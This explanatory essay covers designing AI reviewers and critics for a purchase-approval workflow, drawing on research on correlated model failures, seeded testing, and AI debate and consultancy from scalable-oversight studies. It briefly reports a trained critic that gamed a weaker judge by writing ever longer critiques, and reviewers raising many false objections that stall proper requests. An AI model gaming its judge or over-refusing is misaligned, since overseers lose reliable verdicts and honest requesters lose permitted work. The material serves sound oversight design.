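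In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found both correlated failures and a large benefit from combining models. They had AI agents write the same missile-launch program many times, kept the 48 versions that passed a screening test and ran each on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures had been independent. Yet voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

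Many of the shared failures occurred where the program's specification was difficult or ambiguous. Purchasing policies have the same weakness. If the policy exempts "compatible equipment" from bidding but doesn't define "compatible", every reviewer may read it in Ana's favour. Defining the term in the policy would help more than buying another model.

### What no reviewer can see in Ana's file

Ana's file leaves out the rival product that costs $39,000, so it would look the same if no rival existed. A model that reviews the request using only the file must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, no matter who built the model. It may have learned about the rival in training, but the company can't count on that.

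*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much this matters. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI replied that the documents it had found didn't contain the answer. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in any of three attempts. When the judge could also read the documents, it noticed that one gave a price per square foot.

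Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on a large set of claims with three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flagged and the share of sound claims it did not flag, so guessing scores 50%. The worst judge with access to the source documents scored 77.5%, while the best judge without them scored 58.7%, so access to the evidence mattered far more than the quality of the judge.

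The same thing can happen with purchase requests. Suppose that half of all improper requests have a fault that a reader could find in the file, and half have one that appears only in outside records. Two reviewers from different developers read the file and nothing else. Each misses 10% of the visible faults, independently of the other, and all of the hidden ones. Both then miss

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5%

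of the improper requests. Over all the improper requests, φ is 0.82, even though the models' errors on the visible faults are completely unrelated. Their shared dependence on Ana's file creates the whole correlation.

Now replace one of them with a fresh instance of the other's model, and let it search outside records. Assume the worst about its weights, so that it misses exactly the same 10% of visible faults as the first reviewer, and that it misses 20% of the hidden ones. Both reviewers now miss

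0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 15%

of the improper requests. The same-model pair does much better because one of its members isn't limited to the file.

The reviewer won't find the rival in the supplier's own records, so Ben's company would need to provide a product catalogue, other suppliers' specifications or a web search that Ana doesn't control. More documents aren't always better. When Kumar and colleagues supplied a plausible but wrong document, the judge raised more false alarms. They also found that the most relevant 11% of the right source was almost as useful as all of it.

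A reviewer can also disregard good evidence. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI judges often failed to follow a reference answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training. A model that learned that an older version of the rival's product didn't fit might overlook a newer specification showing that the product now fits. Requiring the reviewer to cite the line that supports each conclusion would make such a mistake easier for Ben to spot.

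Fixed rules avoid this problem. When a program compares the price in the request with the supplier's quotation, the result doesn't depend on beliefs about the product or preferences in writing style. Ghanem recommends such checks wherever they cover the fault, but notes that their coverage is limited. For example, a rule can check that Ana listed two alternatives, but not whether they were sensible.

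Kumar and colleagues tested a check that falls between a rule and a chatbot, a small model that only determines whether one statement follows from another. With access to the source, it found 92.7% of the errors in one set of texts, compared with 91.5% for a full AI judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms than the judge. But it did little better than guessing on summaries that reworded their source. A company could use such a model to check Ana's statements against a specification, but not to weigh her whole case.

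### The case for a reviewer with the same model

A company has good reasons to choose the model it already has. Using a second developer means signing another contract and letting another firm see confidential purchasing data. The company may also have chosen its model because it was the best at this kind of work, and the harm from what a weaker reviewer misses can outweigh the benefit of its making different errors.

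Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of improper requests. A second instance of the same model also misses 10%, and its misses correlate with the first reviewer's at φ = 0.68, so 7.1% of improper requests get past both. A cheaper model from another developer has less correlated misses (φ = 0.40) but misses 30% of improper requests. Pairing it with the first reviewer lets 8.5% through, which is worse than using the second instance.

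A reviewer model from another developer can also raise false alarms because it lacks knowledge that the first model has. In Song's experiment, about 9% of such reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, most often because they treated a real feature or tool as nonexistent. A model that reviews purchases might reject a request for a new product for the same reason.

Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. If Ana's assistant and the company's reviewer interpret the policy the same way, an honest requester can find out early what the reviewer will reject, but a dishonest one can test versions of a request on the assistant until one passes. The company can reduce that risk by giving its reviewer records that Ana's assistant can't see.

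Different instructions may also make instances of the same model less alike. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model distinct roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and φ fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. That is nearly as low as the 0.40 they got by mixing two models. Telling a reviewer to oppose the request takes this idea further but has its own risks.

For Ana's $48,000 exception, the first step should be a review by a fresh instance with the company's instructions and access to market data. This removes her control over five of the six shared things and leaves only the weights in common. A model from a second developer is worth adding if tests show that it catches improper requests the first reviewer misses.

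### Measuring φ with seeded requests

A company can test whether a second AI model is independent by seeding, which means putting requests with known faults through its reviewers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that the number of providers or model families is a poor guide to independence, and that an audit should compare the models' behavior and actual failures.

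The purchasing department might prepare 200 improper requests based on past cases. Some would have a fault in the file, such as a price that doesn't match the quotation, and others would omit a cheaper product that a search could find. Each reviewer would judge every request without seeing the other's verdict. The results might look like this:

| | Second reviewer catches it | Second reviewer misses it |
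|---|---|---|
| First reviewer catches it | 171 | 9 |
| First reviewer misses it | 9 | 11 |

Each reviewer misses 20 requests, or 10%, and both miss 11, or 5.5%, so φ is 0.5. With only 11 shared misses, the true joint miss rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 10%, so the company shouldn't choose between two reviewers because of a small difference in φ.

The 11 shared misses are also worth reading one by one. If most involve products missing from the file, the reviewers need better records. If most involve the same policy clause, that clause needs rewriting. Another developer's model is the natural remedy only if the reviewers had the evidence and a clear rule but still made the same mistake.

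The test should also include sound requests, because a reviewer that refuses everything never misses a fault. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of sound requests and these errors are unrelated, at least one reviewer will refuse 9.75% of them. If the errors are correlated with a φ of 0.5, the figure falls to 7.4%. Correlated errors are harmful when reviewers miss faults, but they also mean that a second reviewer delays fewer honest requesters.

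Test results also depend on who writes the requests. Ghanem proposes comparing a reviewer's miss rate on flaws from a particular model with its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If the reviewer misses 24% of improper requests that Ana's assistant drafted and 12% of equally difficult ones that people wrote, the ratio of the two rates is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the assistant's improper requests are no harder for this reviewer to catch than those written by people.

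A high ratio doesn't prove self-preference, since polished drafts may fool every reviewer. The company should run an unrelated model on the same two sets to see whether it has the same difficulty. The company should also check whether the reviewer is lenient in general. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which tests AI reviewers with errors planted in scientific papers, warns that a judge that is lenient with everyone can appear to favour its own family.

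The company needs cases with trusted answers to check the reviewers' verdicts against. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses such cases to estimate the correlation between judges' errors, and a purchasing department could collect them from requests that auditors have already investigated. The department should keep some of the cases secret from requesters and from anyone who adjusts the reviewers, so that they can't tune the reviewers to pass the test. It should also repeat the test whenever a developer updates a model, because the old φ was measured before the update.

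The company could test Ben the same way, by showing him the AI's verdict on a random half of the seeded requests and hiding it on the rest. If he and the AI miss the same requests much more often when he sees its verdict first, the company should show it to him only after he has decided.

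## Reviewers instructed to argue against the request

A second AI can have good records and careful instructions and still approve Ana's request too easily, because nobody has asked it to look for reasons to refuse. The company could assign that job in three ways. A critic is an AI that lists objections to the request. In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person or another AI. A human challenger is a colleague, such as a buyer in the purchasing department, who looks for reasons to refuse.

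A reviewer instructed to argue against a request is not necessarily independent. If a new instance of the assistant's model reads only Ana's file, it may object to a vague delivery date and a short warranty but never mention the $39,000 rival offer.

### One adviser and a judge who knows less

Most experiments on AI critics and debates come from AI safety research on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI consultant defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A judge who knows less than the consultant questions it and then chooses an answer.

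*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. Ben is too when he reads what Ana's assistant wrote, because Ana chose the side it argues for and most of what he knows about the purchase comes from her file. However, Ben can look things up, and most requests are proper, so Ana's assistant argues for a wrong answer much less often than the consultant does.

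Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI advisers could read. The advisers could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Judges chose between two answers, with these results:

| Judges | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
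| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% correct | 54% | 76% |

People did badly when the consultant was defending the wrong answer, most often because they failed to get it to reveal the key passages. Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the best. This made AI judges less accurate with a consultant but more accurate with a debate. If this applies to approvals, better assistants will make Ben's decisions worse when nobody argues the other side.

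Those judges had no other access to the story, so debate may have helped mainly by bringing out evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI judges that were mostly weaker than the advisers. Debate beat consultancy throughout. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone.

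Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how an honest assistant behaves. It convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at spotting its wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. That trade-off is less attractive for purchases, because nearly all requests are proper.

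### When critics and debates help

Two later experiments tested people on questions where many of them started with a mistaken belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). In 140 of the consultancy sessions, a judge who started with the right answer faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, and the judge kept the right answer in only 49% of those sessions. Ben could start with a sound doubt about Ana's purchase and lose it as he reads her file.

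*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, so more than four in ten answers were still wrong, and it did not improve after a consultancy. Combining several people's separate votes brought accuracy to 62.5%, but letting groups discuss the debate before giving a final answer added nothing. Two managers who must both approve a large exception should therefore each record a decision before they confer.

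AI judges gained less from seeing both sides of the argument. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but most other models showed no significant gain, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company therefore can't assume that an AI will judge well just because it was given both sides.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why results vary so much. One AI solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than they did without the critic, and rejected right ones about as often.

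The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. Where it didn't help, it seemed to discourage the judge from checking. In one such combination, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule, but there is a clear danger that Ben will read an objection and Ana's reply, decide which sounds better, and never open the specification.

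Elasky and colleagues also found that almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from further rounds of argument. Ana's assistant has already made the case for her purchase, so adding one critic is enough to turn Ben's consultancy into a short debate.

Critics can also learn to persuade a judge instead of being right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI as judge. The judge stayed reliable for longer than in training without a critic. But in early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room for nuance.

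A purchasing critic can develop the same fault without such training. If the company judges the critic by how many requests Ben refuses, whoever adjusts its instructions will tend to make it more persuasive, whether or not its objections are sound.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Psychologists have studied whether it matters if a dissenter is sincere. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each learned that two others agreed with her on a low figure. In some groups, another member argued for a high figure, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical because the researchers had written them in advance.

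Role-played dissent mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helped if the group knew what the devil's advocate really believed. People produced more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with any version of the devil's advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

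An AI critic is like the devil's advocate, because Ben knows the company told it to object. If he already favours the purchase, he may think of an answer to each objection and end up more confident. But these experiments measured how well dissent stimulates thought, and Ben mainly needs a fact. If the critic shows him a specification that lists the company's equipment as compatible with a cheaper product, he can check the specification whether or not anyone sincerely opposes the purchase.

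Devil's advocates also have some strengths. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer than groups using dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a counter-plan, but they identified better assumptions. Ana's claim that no other product works is the sort of assumption that needs testing.

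When the company wants a human challenger, it should look for someone with real doubts. A buyer who has dealt with the rival supplier will probably challenge Ana better than a colleague whose turn it is to object.

### Effective challenge in banks

US bank supervisors have long expected people to challenge the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as estimating loan losses. In SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter, the Federal Reserve called this "effective challenge" and defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. The Federal Reserve wrote that effective challenge depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence.

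On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, which now depends on expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. SR 11-7 listed incentives instead of independence. The older wording is arguably better for approvals, because a challenger can be independent of Ana and still have no incentive to look hard for problems.

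The new guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which it leaves to each bank's own risk management, so it would not cover Ana's assistant or an AI critic even if she worked at a large bank. The OCC, one of the other two agencies, wrote in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems. That request was still planned in July, when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

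Effective challenge is still a useful test for a critic. The company can measure the critic's expertise with seeded requests and protect its independence by denying Ana access to its settings. But an AI has no standing in the organisation, so its objections will change nothing unless a rule requires someone to answer them.

### What false objections cost

In the debate experiments, a large share of the answers were wrong. Improper requests are much rarer, so even a good critic will mostly object to proper ones. Let π be the share of requests that are improper, r the share of improper requests that the critic objects to, and f the share of proper requests that it objects to. The share of its objections that are right is then

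πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are improper, and the critic objects to 90% of those and to 10% of the proper ones. It catches 90 of the 100 improper requests and objects to 990 of the 9,900 proper ones, so one in 12 of its 1,080 objections is right.

If an approver needs ten minutes to check each objection, the 1,080 objections take 180 hours, or two hours for every improper request caught. Requiring stronger evidence before the critic can object reduces the work but misses more improper requests. The first three rows below are invented settings for one critic. The last two use rates from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), in which AI reviewers accepted or rejected a model's answers to 100 difficult mathematics problems.

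| Reviewer | Improper requests caught | Proper requests objected to | Total objections | Share that are right | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 90 of 100 | 10% | 1,080 | 8% | 180 |
| Medium threshold | 80 of 100 | 3% | 377 | 21% | 63 |
| High threshold | 70 of 100 | 1% | 169 | 41% | 28 |
| Tanveer's reviewer using the same model | 85 of 100 | 35% | 3,550 | 2% | 592 |
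| Tanveer's reviewer from another family | 56 of 100 | 2% | 254 | 22% | 42 |

Tanveer's same-model reviewer looks better when judged only by the errors it caught, but it would overwhelm a purchasing department. The rates are rough because they come from 48 wrong answers and 52 right ones, and reviewing purchases is a different task.

The low threshold may still be worth its cost. If an approver's time costs $60 an hour, checking an objection costs $10. Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 911 objections and catches 20 more improper requests, at about $455 each. That is worth paying if each of those requests would waste $9,000, as Ana's would, but not if most would waste a few hundred dollars. This estimate also leaves out the delay to honest requesters.

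It also assumes that approvers check every objection equally carefully. After eleven false alarms in a row, Ben may start dismissing objections unread. If he ignores more than 22% of the low-threshold critic's correct objections, he catches fewer improper requests than he would by carefully checking every objection from the high-threshold critic.

Risk tiers let the company use a low threshold only where improper requests are common. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests are exceptions like Ana's, and these include 60 of the 100 improper requests. With the low threshold for exceptions and the high threshold for everything else, the critic catches 82 improper requests and raises 266 objections. That is 91% of the improper requests it would catch using the low threshold for everything, with a quarter of the objections.

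*Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that, for most of the systems it tested, fewer than 10% of the flags raised on unaltered scientific papers were clearly false, though flags about mathematics were much less reliable. But an accurate flag can still waste Ben's time if it is unimportant, like a missing delivery date on page three of Ana's file. The critic should therefore have to name the policy condition the request would fail if the objection is right.

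### A critic for Ana's request

For exceptions like Ana's, the purchasing department should choose the critic's model and write its instructions. Someone outside the department, perhaps in internal audit, should approve any changes, and neither Ana nor Ben should be able to make them. The instructions should be a detailed checklist. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, one AI agent found more of the planted errors when detailed instructions replaced a one-sentence instruction. The share it found rose by 32 percentage points in astrophysics papers and 39 in machine learning papers.

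The review would then run as follows:

1. **The critic starts without Ana's justification.** The system gives it the policy, the price, the purpose of the purchase and the exemption Ana is claiming. It also gets the asset register and a quotation that came directly from the supplier.
2. **It searches for alternatives.** It must consult a product catalogue and rival makers' specifications, and save what it finds. In Ana's case it finds the $39,000 product and a specification that lists the company's equipment as compatible.
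3. **It reads the justification.** It compares each important claim with the records and with its own search results.
4. **It writes up to three objections, in no more than 150 words altogether.** Each one names the policy condition at stake, links to the relevant line of a record and explains what evidence would settle the matter. If the critic has no objection, it reports that and lists where it searched.
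5. **Ana replies once.** She must answer each objection with a record, change the request or withdraw it.
6. **Ben decides.** He first notes a provisional view from the form and the records, then reads the objections, Ana's replies and her justification. He opens the record behind each objection and marks the objection as confirmed, refuted or unresolved. A buyer investigates anything unresolved before Ben can approve.

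The critic searches before reading any account of the problem, because an account can steer whoever reads it. In Elasky and colleagues' logic puzzles, judges erred mostly because they adopted the first AI's framing of its answer. If the critic first reads a paragraph about why only one product is compatible, it may check the paragraph's details and never look for another product.

The reviewer's search for evidence has to be compulsory. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* describes an AI agent that could download the papers an article cited but never did. A system that had to read them caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics papers, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. They probably know less about specialised factory equipment, so compulsory reading may help there.

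Ana has to answer the objections because she knows the equipment, but Ben decides whether her answers are good enough. She might show that the rival product needs a $12,000 adapter, which brings its total cost to $51,000. That would make her supplier the cheaper choice, but her claim that no other product works would still be false. Ben should refuse the exemption and ask for bids, or find another provision of the policy that allows the purchase.

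The log should contain the critic's instructions and model version, all its searches (including those that found nothing), the notes it made before reading the justification, its objections, Ana's replies and Ben's marks. The company should add what it later learns about the purchase. It can then estimate how often the critic's objections are right and adjust the threshold. To estimate how many improper requests the critic misses, the company also needs to plant some improper requests as tests and audit a random sample of the requests that drew no objection.

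### Objections to the design

Ana still describes what she needs. If she specifies a feature that only her preferred supplier offers, no rival will meet the specification, and the critic may find nothing wrong. Telling the critic what the purchase is for helps, because it can then check whether the feature is necessary. But Ana writes the purpose too, and a buyer who knows the equipment may be the only person who recognises a specification written around one product.

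The requester can also still rehearse with her own assistant. Given a checklist similar to the critic's, it can predict many of the critic's objections and help her prepare replies, but she can't remove the rival from a catalogue she doesn't control.

False objections can make sound requests worse. When Tanveer's same-model reviewer rejected 18 correct answers, the model that had written them kept 15 and replaced the other three with wrong ones. Ana could switch to an unsuitable product just to get past the critic. She should be free to reply that an objection is mistaken, and objections should not count against her until Ben has confirmed them.

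Ben may also treat the lack of an objection as approval. If the low-threshold critic catches 90% of improper requests, only about one in 900 of the requests it doesn't object to is improper, so he would be right to relax somewhat. If it catches only 50% and objects to 1% of proper requests, the figure is about one in 200. Both critics would show him the same message, "no objection found", so he couldn't tell which one he had without seeded tests.

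This arrangement may be more elaborate than necessary. In Ana's case the useful step is the search, and a program that only lists the three closest products with their prices might help Ben just as much. The company can test this by giving approvers the same seeded requests with a plain list, with the critic's objections, or with neither, and comparing how many improper requests they catch, how many proper ones they refuse, and how long they take. If the list works as well as the critic, the company should use it instead.
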